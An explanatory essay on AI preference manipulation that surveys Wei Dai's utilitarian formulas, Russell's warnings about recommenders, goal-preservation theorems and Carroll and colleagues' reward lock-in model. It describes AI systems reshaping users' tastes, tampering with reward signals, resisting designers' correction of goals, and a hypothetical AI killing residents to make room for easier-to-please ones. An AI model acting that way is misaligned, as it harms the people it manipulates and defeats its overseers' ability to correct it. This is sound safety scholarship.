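# Whether a stable specification of human preferences prevents AI from reshaping them

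## Why might an AI change people instead of the world?

Preference change is a problem in AI safety because an AI built to satisfy human preferences can reach that goal in two ways. It can change the world to fit what people want, or it can change people so that they want what they get. An AI that did the second might achieve its goal completely and leave people content with a life they would once have rejected.

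A common reply is that an AI that changes people has the wrong kind of goal, and that it would gain nothing by changing them if it had a correct, fixed record of their preferences. Whether this is true depends on the exact meaning of several terms that people use loosely.

### Preferences, scores and learning

A preference is a comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose proposal for safe AI centres on preferences, applies the comparison to whole futures. In the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022), he describes a person's preferences as a ranking of all possible futures, covering everything that matters. Nobody could write such a ranking down, and people don't fully know their own. Russell gives the example of durian, a fruit that some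 people love and others find disgusting. He doesn't know which he would feel, so he can't say how he ranks a future in which he eats it every day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines a utility function as a function that assigns real numbers to consequences. Consequences that a person ranks higher get higher numbers. For example, if a city resident ranks clean air above light haze, and light haze above smog, their utility function might give clean air 10, light haze 6 and smog 1.

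A reward function scores each action and its result, and designers build the AI to collect the largest total. In reinforcement learning, which relies on these scores, the system tries various behaviours and becomes more likely to repeat those that raise its score, as Quanta Magazine explains in an article on Russell's work. Designers often add a discount factor, a number that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Even with a discount, the system can accept a low score now in return for higher ones later, because it maximises the total.

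Russell thinks it is impossible to write a complete reward function by hand for an AI acting in the real world, because nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal and exception. In value learning, the alternative, the AI infers what people value from evidence, mostly their behaviour, and acts on its best estimate. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Gemini, a two-armed robot at the University of Texas (unrelated to Google's model), which watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. One demonstration doesn't show whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but a few more are enough to distinguish the two. Chatbots learn from people's judgments in a similar way. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) describes how thousands of people ranked possible answers for ChatGPT, which learned from the rankings a measure of quality that it could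 then use to improve.

Value learning gives an AI a method for finding out what people prefer, but doesn't specify when to measure those preferences. If the AI's actions change them, the preferences it learned before acting will differ from the ones it would learn afterwards, and someone has to decide which count.

### An easier way to satisfy everyone

The worry about changing people began as a puzzle in ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that an action is good if it satisfies people's preferences, taken together, as far as possible. In May 2007, a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether the theory had a problem. If it is about making preferences and the universe coincide, he wrote, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a post by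 the computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) on the discussion site LessWrong, brought the question to a wider audience.

A human utilitarian can shrug this off, since no human can rewrite everyone's tastes. Wei Dai imagined a superintelligent AI that could, and gave it the theory as a formula:

U(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i who exists in w

Here w is a world-history, meaning one complete possible course of events, and uᵢ(w) is the utility of that history according to person i. The AI compares the histories it could bring about and picks the one with the highest total utility. The problem is that w also determines who exists and what they come to want, so when the AI chooses a history, it also chooses the people whose preferences are used to evaluate it.

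Suppose a city of 1,000 people wants clean air and puts an AI in charge of getting it. The AI can close factories and reroute traffic, but its best plan still leaves a light haze, so each resident's satisfaction would be 6 out of 10. It could instead leave the air alone and change the residents' tastes so that they enjoy smog. There is plenty of smog, so each resident's satisfaction would then be 10 out of 10. If plans are scored by how well they satisfy the preferences people end up with, cleaning the air earns 6,000 points and changing tastes earns 10,000.

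The example holds even if the AI makes no mistake about the residents. It may know exactly how much they hate smog today and how much they would love it after the change, and knowing more would only help it carry out the plan. The residents would object to having their tastes rewritten, but that objection is another preference, and an AI that can teach people to love smog can presumably change that too.

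(The formula has a gap at this point. It does not specify which preferences to use when one person holds different ones at different times. Persuasion wins only if the later ones count, or at least count for enough.)

Wei Dai also saw a grimmer possibility, in which the AI kills everyone now alive and creates new people who are easier to please. The dead would still count in the total, with low utilities, because they existed in that history. But if space is limited, killing them could still raise the total by making room for the newcomers. Suppose the city has room for only 1,000 people at a time, and being killed gives each resident a score of −3. The AI loses 3,000 points on the residents and gains 10,000 from 1,000 smog-loving newcomers, for a total of 7,000, which is more than the 6,000 it could get by cleaning the air. Persuading the existing residents would score higher, at 10,000,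 unless the newcomers needed so little room that the city could hold 2,000 of them.

### Is a change of wants always bad?

Hal Finney commented on the post that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, so the result would not be a disaster. He added that a long tradition of advice recommends learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Wei Dai replied to the first point that an AI that could not persuade people would modify them physically instead. That answer is fair for an AI as powerful as the one in the thought experiment, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a weaker system.

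Finney's point about the tradition is harder to dismiss. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* considers the same choice between altering the facts and altering the preferences, and argues that it sometimes seems morally right to aim at altering the preferences. Someone who comes to terms with a permanent injury has arguably done well by changing what they want. The case against Wei Dai's formula therefore has to allow for some changes in what people want. The problem is that the formula gives the same score to accepting a permanent injury as to brainwashing a city that could have had cleaner air.

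Wireheading is a cruder way to the same high score. The name comes from running an electric current into the brain's pleasure centre. In experiments from 1954, which *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* recounts, rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever up to 2,000 times an hour to get the current, kept at it for hours until they were exhausted, and lost interest in food and sleep. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* page extends the word to any method that maximises a good feeling directly and so produces a counterfeit of what people value. Applied to AI, the standard example is a machine with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin, as *What is wireheading?* puts it. (The same word can refer to an AI that tampers with its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.)

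Wireheading a person doesn't always change his preferences. A man on a heroin drip might feel wonderful and still want, on the whole, to be at work or with his children. The drip would achieve an AI's goal if that goal were his pleasure, but not if it were satisfying his preferences. But drugs also change what people want. LauraABJ, commenting on Wei Dai's post, pointed out that an addict really does prefer heroin to a normal life, at least during the addiction. An AI that goes by current preferences would then have no grounds to object, and LauraABJ feared that repeated rounds of "maximizing changing utilities" would leave everyone wireheaded in some way.

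### Russell's worry about recommendation algorithms

Russell has applied the concern to software that billions of people use, as well as to hypothetical superintelligence. Social media companies train recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, to maximise clicks or time on the platform. Russell told the World Economic Forum that such an algorithm gets more clicks by changing users than by finding things they already like. The better strategy, he said, is to send people a chain of content that "turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes later.

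An example with invented figures shows how an algorithm could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes than by serving them. Suppose she clicks on 5 of every 10 items that match her existing tastes. A week of unfamiliar, inflammatory material would bring only 3 clicks in 10, but would narrow her tastes so much that she clicks on 8 in 10 from then on. An algorithm that maximises this week's clicks will serve her existing tastes. One that maximises the total over four weeks, with 10 items each week, will change them, because that brings 3 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 27 clicks instead of 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. The algorithm doesn't need to represent preferences to do this, because her mind is part of the environment that its actions affect.

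In his July 2023 submission to the US Senate, Russell wrote that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest that recommenders learn to manipulate users, changing their behaviour over a long period to make them more predictable. He appealed to common sense for the claim that people with extreme views are more predictable, and added that outsiders cannot run large-scale experiments to test any of this because the companies are secretive. That December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) put the claim more flatly, listing recommenders that "gradually modify people's preferences and personalities" among the risks of current AI. Both documents state a concern, and measurements are needed to establish whether real recommenders have such effects and how large they are.

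Russell does not think that giving an algorithm a better goal than maximising clicks would end the problem. In the same interview he called preference change a failure mode of any AI that tries to satisfy human preferences, since one way to satisfy them is to change them "so that they're already satisfied". This includes AI built on his own programme, because the first of his three principles for beneficial machines is that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists among the programme's open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

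Asking people afterwards would not reveal the change. Russell observes that users whom an algorithm has turned into extremists do not resent it. They believe that their new opinions are right and that they were deluded before, so they would rate the system highly.

### Two kinds of record

The argument so far depends on which preferences the AI's score refers to. A *fixed specification* refers to what people prefer at one set time, even if those preferences change. An *updating specification* refers to whatever people prefer at the moment of judging. Here are the city's two plans again, with a score for each resident under both kinds of specification. Residents originally scored clean air 10, haze 6 and smog 1.

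| Plan | Air at the end | Fixed specification (original preferences) | Updating specification (preferences at the end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the air | Light haze | 6 | 6 |
| Make residents enjoy smog | Smog | 1 | 10 |

The AI does best under the updating specification by changing the residents. Changing them is the worse of the two plans under the fixed specification, because their new love of smog earns no points and the smog still counts against the AI. Wei Dai next moved in this direction, with formulas that tie the sum to the people who exist at a particular time.

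A fixed specification can also serve people badly when their interests change. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks readers to imagine that a friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks they read everything about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing them articles about the illness after everyone has moved on. That feed is slow to update, whereas a fixed specification would never update and so would have the same fault permanently. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that they should take account of what users say matters to them now, and notes that in October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. A feed that followed those descriptions closely would have a specification that updates, but it would also choose what users read before they wrote the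 next description, and so could influence what they wrote.

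## Why would a fixed record of people's preferences stop this?

The argument that a fixed specification removes the reward for changing people has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The AI judges every plan by the goal it has when it makes the choice.
2. That goal contains people's preferences as they are now.
3. The record of those preferences is correct.
4. The record includes how people feel about being altered, and they dislike it.

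The AI would therefore lose something by implanting wants in people and gain nothing by satisfying those wants. An AI that understood this would have no reason to make people easier to please.

The scores of 6 for light haze and 1 for smog don't include how the city's residents feel about having their tastes rewritten. Suppose they dislike it enough to lower the score by one point each. Cleaning the air still scores 6 per resident, while making them enjoy smog scores 1 − 1 = 0.

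The fourth premise matters because the AI could both clean the air to a light haze and rewrite everyone's tastes. If the record left out people's dislike of being altered, this combined plan would score 6, the same as cleaning the air alone, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either. With the dislike included, the combined plan scores 5, so the AI prefers to clean the air alone.

### Why the AI would keep its goal

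If an AI finds it easier to change people than to change the world, it might find it easier still to change the record of their preferences. An AI that could edit its own goal could give every outcome a 10 and stop working. The first premise rules this out, and it rests on the goal-preservation argument. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self is still working towards it.

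The usual illustration is Gandhi and a pill that would make him a killer. Gandhi refuses it because he judges the pill by what he values now, and he doesn't want people to die. He would be happy to kill after taking it, but that gives him no reason to take it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. They compared three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite its own utility function at any step:

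- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function, but fails to predict that rewriting itself will change how it behaves.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present function and predicts the effects of rewriting correctly.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum, whatever happens in the game. For the hedonistic agent, typing the command is an optimal plan. The realistic agent doesn't type it, because its current utility function counts wins, and a future self with permanent maximum utility would have no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command and might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if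 a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, any changes it makes to itself will leave it acting optimally by its original utility function.

Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

Goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the AI reflects on this goal, it sees that pursuing it leads to the cheesecakes it wants, so it finds nothing to correct. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts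 to repair a goal they specified wrongly. An error in the record of people's preferences would therefore be hard to remove.

Goal preservation also protects an updating specification, which limits what the argument can prove. A woman whose goal is to wear the latest fashions, for example, replaces her clothes every season, but her goal stays the same. If she gained control of the fashion industry, she could achieve that goal, without changing it, by declaring that next year's fashion is whatever she already owns.

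An AI with the goal "give people whatever they want at the time" is in her position. It would refuse to rewrite that goal, as Gandhi refuses the pill, but it could still gain by changing what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out the same gap in the chess theorem. The theorem shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but the agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. Goal preservation helps the city's residents only if the goal already contains their present preferences, which is the second premise.

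### Is it the forest that matters, or getting our wish?

Whether a goal should contain people's present preferences depends on what is good about people getting what they want, which is an older question in ethics. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate two readings of preference utilitarianism that answer it differently. Österberg defends the *satisfaction reading*, on which the good thing is that a preference is satisfied. Rabinowicz defends the *object reading*, on which the good thing is whatever people prefer.

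Rabinowicz (1996) uses the rainforest as an example in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a short Swedish version of his side of the debate. Suppose we want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. On the satisfaction reading, it is good that we get our wish, while on the object reading, it is good that the forest survives.

The two readings give different answers when preferences change. If everyone stopped caring about the forest, there would be nothing wrong with felling it on the satisfaction reading. On the object reading, the forest's survival could still be good, provided that we actually want it to survive even if we stop caring. Reviewing the debate, van Roojen (1996) similarly says that the satisfaction reading depends on the desires people would have in the imagined situation, while the object reading depends on the desires they actually have. In the city example, once the residents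 love smog, it scores 10 on the satisfaction reading but still scores 1 on the object reading.

Rabinowicz argues that the object reading fits how people want things. Someone who is curious about relativity wants to understand relativity. She needn't also wish for her wishes to come true, and she may not think of her goal as "understanding relativity, provided that I want to". Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, makes the same point with the example of Ronnie, who wants to dance. Ronnie is attracted to the dancing, not to the combination of dancing and wanting to dance.

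Rabinowicz also borrows an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. If satisfaction is the only good, the things people want have no value in themselves. Yet the theory works only if people keep wanting them, because someone who wanted only to have their wants satisfied would have no other wants to satisfy.

The main objection to the object reading is that it is no longer utilitarian. Utilitarians care about welfare, or how well people's lives go for them, and McNaughton and Garrard (1996) point out that on the object reading a forest can be valuable even if its survival satisfies nobody. If the city's 1,000 residents came to love smog on their own, an AI built on this reading would keep clearing the air even though they would prefer it to stop.

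Rabinowicz thinks actual preferences must take priority over hypothetical ones, because if every conceivable point of view counted, they might cancel one another out. He admits that he isn't sure how to argue for this. His reply seems inadequate to the objection, since smog-lovers who really exist have actual preferences.

Philosophers have paid the distinction little attention. Van Weelden suggests this is because the two readings can agree completely about how well off any given person is. They may still differ about prospects that nobody has realised, a possibility Van Weelden credits to a reviewer. An AI choosing between plans compares such prospects, so the distinction can determine which plan it chooses, even though it hardly affects the assessment of a finished life.

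The object reading still leaves open when people must hold the preferences that count. When Rabinowicz writes of actual preferences, he is contrasting actual situations with imaginary ones, not today's preferences with tomorrow's. If an AI changes the residents so that they love smog, that love is as actual as their earlier hatred of it was. A designer who wants a fixed specification has to add that only the preferences people held at a particular time count.

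One defence of adding a date comes from *preference-affecting views*, which hold that satisfying people's existing preferences is good but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them has no value. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules defends these views with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson imagines being happily married, with a career in philosophy and a love of mountain biking. A pill would erase all these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, but make his life more satisfying overall. If satisfaction is all that matters, he should take the pill. St. Jules thinks the pill could be worse for Arneson if he would rather keep his attachments.

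One might reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them, especially when they neglect what they will want later. St. Jules accepts this for ordinary neglect, where people will have those later wants anyway. But Arneson will never want to do nothing but read unless he takes the pill, so he lets nobody down by refusing it.

Preference-affecting views differ over which preferences count. Some count only the preferences that exist now, which amounts to a fixed specification. Others count any preference that would exist whatever the AI did. Suppose a ten-year-old in the city will want safer streets when she has children, whatever the AI does. A fixed specification leaves out that future preference, which the wider view includes. Under both views, a love of smog that the AI created would not count in its favor.

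St. Jules also considers a compromise that gives some weight to newly created satisfaction, so that a large enough gain could justify the pill, but rejects it as imposing too much on people. Under this compromise, an AI that could make smog enjoyable enough would again put the city at risk.

### Writing the idea into an AI's goal

Technical researchers have built versions of the fixed record into formal models. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, describe a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, on what the two players do, and on a parameter θ, which represents the human's preference state: everything in their mind that affects how they judge outcomes. The human knows θ. The robot doesn't, and has to infer it from what the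 human does. (It isn't meant to copy the human's tastes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that they want coffee, without wanting any itself.)

In one of their examples the human and the robot make office supplies. If the robot makes p paperclips and q staples, the reward is:

θp + (1 − θ)q

Here θ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means a stronger preference for paperclips. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.2, 90 staples earn 0.8 × 90 = 72, a mixed batch earns 50, and 90 paperclips earn 18. A robot that could persuade the human to care only about paperclips would raise θ to 1 and earn 90. The game doesn't allow this. The players' actions change the state of the world, but θ keeps its starting value, so the robot can gain only by learning what θ is.

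The result follows from the model's assumption that nobody's preferences ever change, so it doesn't show what a robot would do if they could. The designer of a real robot would have to decide whether θ means what the human wanted on the first day or what the human wants now.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, do let the reward function change. They write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent, choosing at time k, maximises the sum over all later times t of

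R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

It therefore scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force when that state arrives. An agent that uses *current-RF optimisation* ("RF" is short for reward function) maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Only a subscript has changed, but the agent now scores every future state by the reward function in force when it chooses. If Θ represented the tastes of the city's residents, the current-RF agent would get no reward for making them love smog.

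A small grid containing rocks and diamonds illustrates this. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also switch the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent switches both rewards on and collects everything. A current-RF agent that foresees how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its present goal would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

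These results depend on several assumptions, including that the reward function doesn't itself affect the rest of the world. That may be true of a setting in a computer, but people act on their preferences, so even an AI with a fixed goal could have a reason to change them.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

An AI that starts out ignorant of people's preferences has to learn its goal while pursuing it, and it might then steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a property that prevents this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts about the environment that the AI is in, and not on what the AI does. In symbols:

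P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over all environments μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The left side is the probability that the learning process ρ settles on a reward function R, given the complete history h of the AI's actions and observations. On the right, P(μ | h, ξ) is the probability the AI should assign to being in environment μ, given the same history and its initial beliefs ξ. The rule η assigns reward functions to environments. The AI's actions affect the right side only through h. They can give the AI better evidence about which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

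The paper's running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker earns 10 points of reward, and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, then asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. The child will ask the mother even if doing so reduces the reward by a point under either career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 point from asking the father.

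An AI can still manipulate its reward even if it can't shift the odds of which outcome will be rewarded. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the change doesn't shift the odds. The program will still make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

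Simulations of the career example produced another failure. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another, and defined the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the standard agent went straight for the money without asking either of them. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so its estimated score was 4.9, which is half of the banker's 10 points minus 0.1 for the step. Its true score was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

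A simpler example is an AI told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, the AI can't affect it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the AI can write its own reward. The first instruction is like a fixed specification, and the second is like an updating one. A third instruction could refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can't influence that either, even though the date is in the future.

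Armstrong and colleagues concede that uninfluenceable learning has a practical drawback. Designers have to settle a great deal in advance, even the definitions of "asking" and "parent", because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues, who class the human-and-robot game as uninfluenceable learning, add that such an AI still has a reason to gather information about people's preferences and might interrogate them forcibly to get it.

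### Serving one generation for ever

The remaining difficulty is the date. Wei Dai's first formula counted everyone who exists at any time in a world-history, which gave the AI a reason to create people who were easy to please. In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* he tried a second:

U′(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i alive at the time of decision

Newcomers who love smog don't exist when the AI makes its choice, so it gains nothing by creating them. But the AI's goal depends on who is alive at the time of each decision, so the goal changes as people die and others are born. This makes the AI *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it will later reject plans it now ranks highest.

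Suppose that all 1,000 residents score quiet streets 8 and streets full of music 3. In a hundred years they will all be dead, and the 1,000 people then alive will have the opposite tastes. If the AI leaves its goal alone, its later self will fill the streets with music, which is worth 3,000 points to the people it serves today. If it rewrites its goal so that it serves today's residents permanently, the streets will stay quiet, which is worth 8,000. It rewrites the goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Its new formula is Wei Dai's third:

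U″(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i alive at T₀

T₀ is permanently fixed at the moment of rewriting. This makes the AI consistent, but Wei Dai doubted that utilitarians would want one generation's preferences to shape the whole future of the universe. He mentioned an approach by the economist Robin Hanson that would also count past, future and merely possible people. One commenter observed that if every logically possible utility function got equal weight, they would all cancel out, because each has an exact opposite.

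Another commenter was less troubled by the third formula because many people alive now care about future generations. Their concern would protect those generations to some extent, but only in ways that people alive at T₀ already approve of.

A commenter also questioned whether the AI would rewrite itself at all. "Current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time, and the commenter thought that only a badly programmed AI would treat the third formula as an improvement on the second. This is right about an AI whose goal is to serve whoever is alive at each moment, because it gains nothing by fixing the date. But that goal is an updating specification, so the AI can raise its score by influencing who is alive and what they want.

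Another possible solution is the version of current-RF optimisation that gathered diamonds. It plans as if its present goal would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to fix the date. However, it may undo its own work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area for a while, then pushes them out again to make room for diamonds after its reward function changes.

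## Can an AI that serves only today's preferences still change them?

An AI with a fixed specification may still change human preferences, even though it gains nothing by getting people to approve of what it has done to them. What a person does affects his preferences, so an AI that tries to improve his life by his original standards may change those standards along the way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, presents a formal model of how an AI that serves only a person's current preferences can still influence them. In one example, an AI that serves a man's original preferences turns him into someone who dislikes his life. In another, the AI stops a man from changing his mind.

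### A model in which preferences can change

The standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, lets the person who judges the results change along with the world. It has five parts:

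- S is the set of states that the world outside the person's head could be in.
- Θ is the set of preference states that the person could be in. As well as tastes, a preference state θ can include beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T is the transition function. Given the current state of the world, the current preference state and the AI's action, it specifies how likely each new state of the world and each new preference state is.
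- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward function for preference state θ. It scores a step in which the AI takes action a and the world moves from s to s′.

Each preference state θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores under different θ. A person in one state can also score events that would happen to them in another. For example, they may object today to a future in which an AI has manipulated them, even though they would be happy about it then.

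Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer must decide which preferences should count even without the extra machinery. An ordinary decision process could treat θ as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that takes it into account. If that function scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, the designer has chosen an updating specification, perhaps without noticing. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose which preferences the function should use.

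Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's reward functions and how each action would change them, whereas a real system would have to estimate both. When something goes wrong in their model, the cause can't be a mistaken record of what someone wanted. The examples therefore test the argument for a fixed specification when its third premise, that the record is correct, is true.

### What counts as influence?

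To judge whether an AI has influenced someone, one has to know how they would have turned out without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can always do nothing, and they use the way preferences would develop if it did nothing at every step as the inaction baseline. A plan π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways θ could develop:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

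Influence here, whether good or bad, means a difference from what a person's preferences would otherwise have been, not from what they were at the start. A piano teacher who gives a bored child a taste for Bach influences the child. A teacher also influences a keen pupil by sustaining an enthusiasm that would otherwise have faded, even though the pupil's tastes stay the same.

A goal creates an *incentive to influence* if every plan that is best under that goal influences the person. If one of the best plans leaves the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway, there is no such incentive, because the AI can follow that plan and achieve its goal just as well.

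The baseline is harder to define outside the model. For a household robot, the baseline can be doing nothing, but a social media feed has to show something. Different studies have compared these feeds with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations, and with no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that designers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially unclear.

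In this model, an AI with a fixed specification maximises the expected value of

the sum over all steps t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the person's preference state at the start, so nothing they later come to think affects the score. Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial reward* objective, one of eight they compare. They show that it can still give an AI an incentive to change someone's preferences, although its appeal is that an AI which ignores such changes should have no incentive to cause them.

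### Derek becomes a poet

The main counterexample is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

The AI's best plan under the initial reward objective is to get Derek writing poetry and keep him at it. Once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10. That figure comes from Carroll and colleagues, but the other inputs to this calculation are invented. Suppose each step is a month, and Derek originally scores a month as a poet at 10 and a month without poetry at 0. Over a year, the AI earns 12 × 10 = 120 by making him a poet and 0 by leaving him alone. If he dislikes being a poet from the second month on, his own scores for the remaining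 eleven months total −110.

If the AI had done nothing, Derek would have kept both his ambition and his idle habits. Every optimal plan makes him a poet, which in turn makes him averse to being one. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence him, and its influence moves him away from the preferences the AI serves.

The initial reward objective also sets no limit on how unhappy Derek can become. If Derek the poet scored each month at −1,000, the best plan would be the same, because the objective doesn't count his later scores. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable for an AI to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has, though they don't claim that moment-by-moment satisfaction is the right measure of a life.

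This objective resembles the *present-aim theory* of rationality, which Parfit discussed. The theory says a person should act on the aims he has now, without giving special weight to the ones he will have later. But Derek's present aims change once he becomes a poet. If he followed the theory, he could take up poetry, find that he hated it, and quit.

An AI could do something similar by making a new plan at each step, based on Derek's preferences at that point. Carroll and colleagues say this is essentially the version of current-RF optimisation that gathered diamonds. They calculate that it would push Derek into poetry while he was ambitious and stop encouraging him once he was averse. This AI would still change him, but it wouldn't keep pushing him to pursue an ambition he had lost.

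### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Derek's preferences change when they would otherwise have stayed the same, but a fixed specification can also prevent changes that would otherwise have happened.

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob material about conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions like this:

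| Bob's preference state | AI does nothing | AI shows him the material |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No plan is best by both rows. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him the material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he stops believing.

Suppose the AI records Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state. It receives a reward of 10 for each step in which it does nothing and −100 for each step in which it shows him the material. The AI therefore leaves him alone, and the fixed specification works as its defenders say it should.

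Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first records his preferences. Showing him the material scores 100 at every step, so the AI keeps doing it and he keeps believing. Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that he stops believing anyway. He would then score the material at −100 and want the AI to do nothing. But the AI still uses the original record, which gives 100 for showing the material and −100 for doing nothing, so each time he stops believing, it shows him the material until he becomes a conspiracy theorist again.

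Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They borrow the term from "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society, and apply it to one person whom an AI keeps unnaturally in one preference state. Under their definition, an AI has an incentive to influence someone *towards* a preference state θ if θ is the most likely final state under any best plan, but not under inaction. In lock-in, θ is the state that the AI recorded at the start. Bob's case meets this definition, because he would end up in his natural state if the AI did nothing, but ends up as a conspiracy theorist under its best plan.

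Recording Bob's preferences earlier would help if the designers knew that he had changed. But designers who meet him for the first time know only what he wants now, and their record of it is correct. The argument's third premise requires the record to match what people prefer, not what they would have preferred if nobody had misled them.

Recording Bob's preferences again every month might not help either. By the end of the first month the AI has kept him a believer, so he asks for more of the same, and the new record matches the old one. An AI that made a new plan at each step would do a little better, because it would respect his wishes if he happened to stop believing. Until then, it would go on showing him the material that keeps him a believer.

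In a more ordinary example of the same problem, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Its designers then train it to maximise his long-term reward, as measured by those initial preferences. The chatbot would probably encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

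### Aims, means and side effects

The AI in the smog-filled city wanted to change people, in the sense that their new tastes raised its score directly. A fixed specification removes this motive. (There is one exception. If someone's original preferences include a wish to change, such as a wish to enjoy opera, an AI that serves them will try to bring the change about.)

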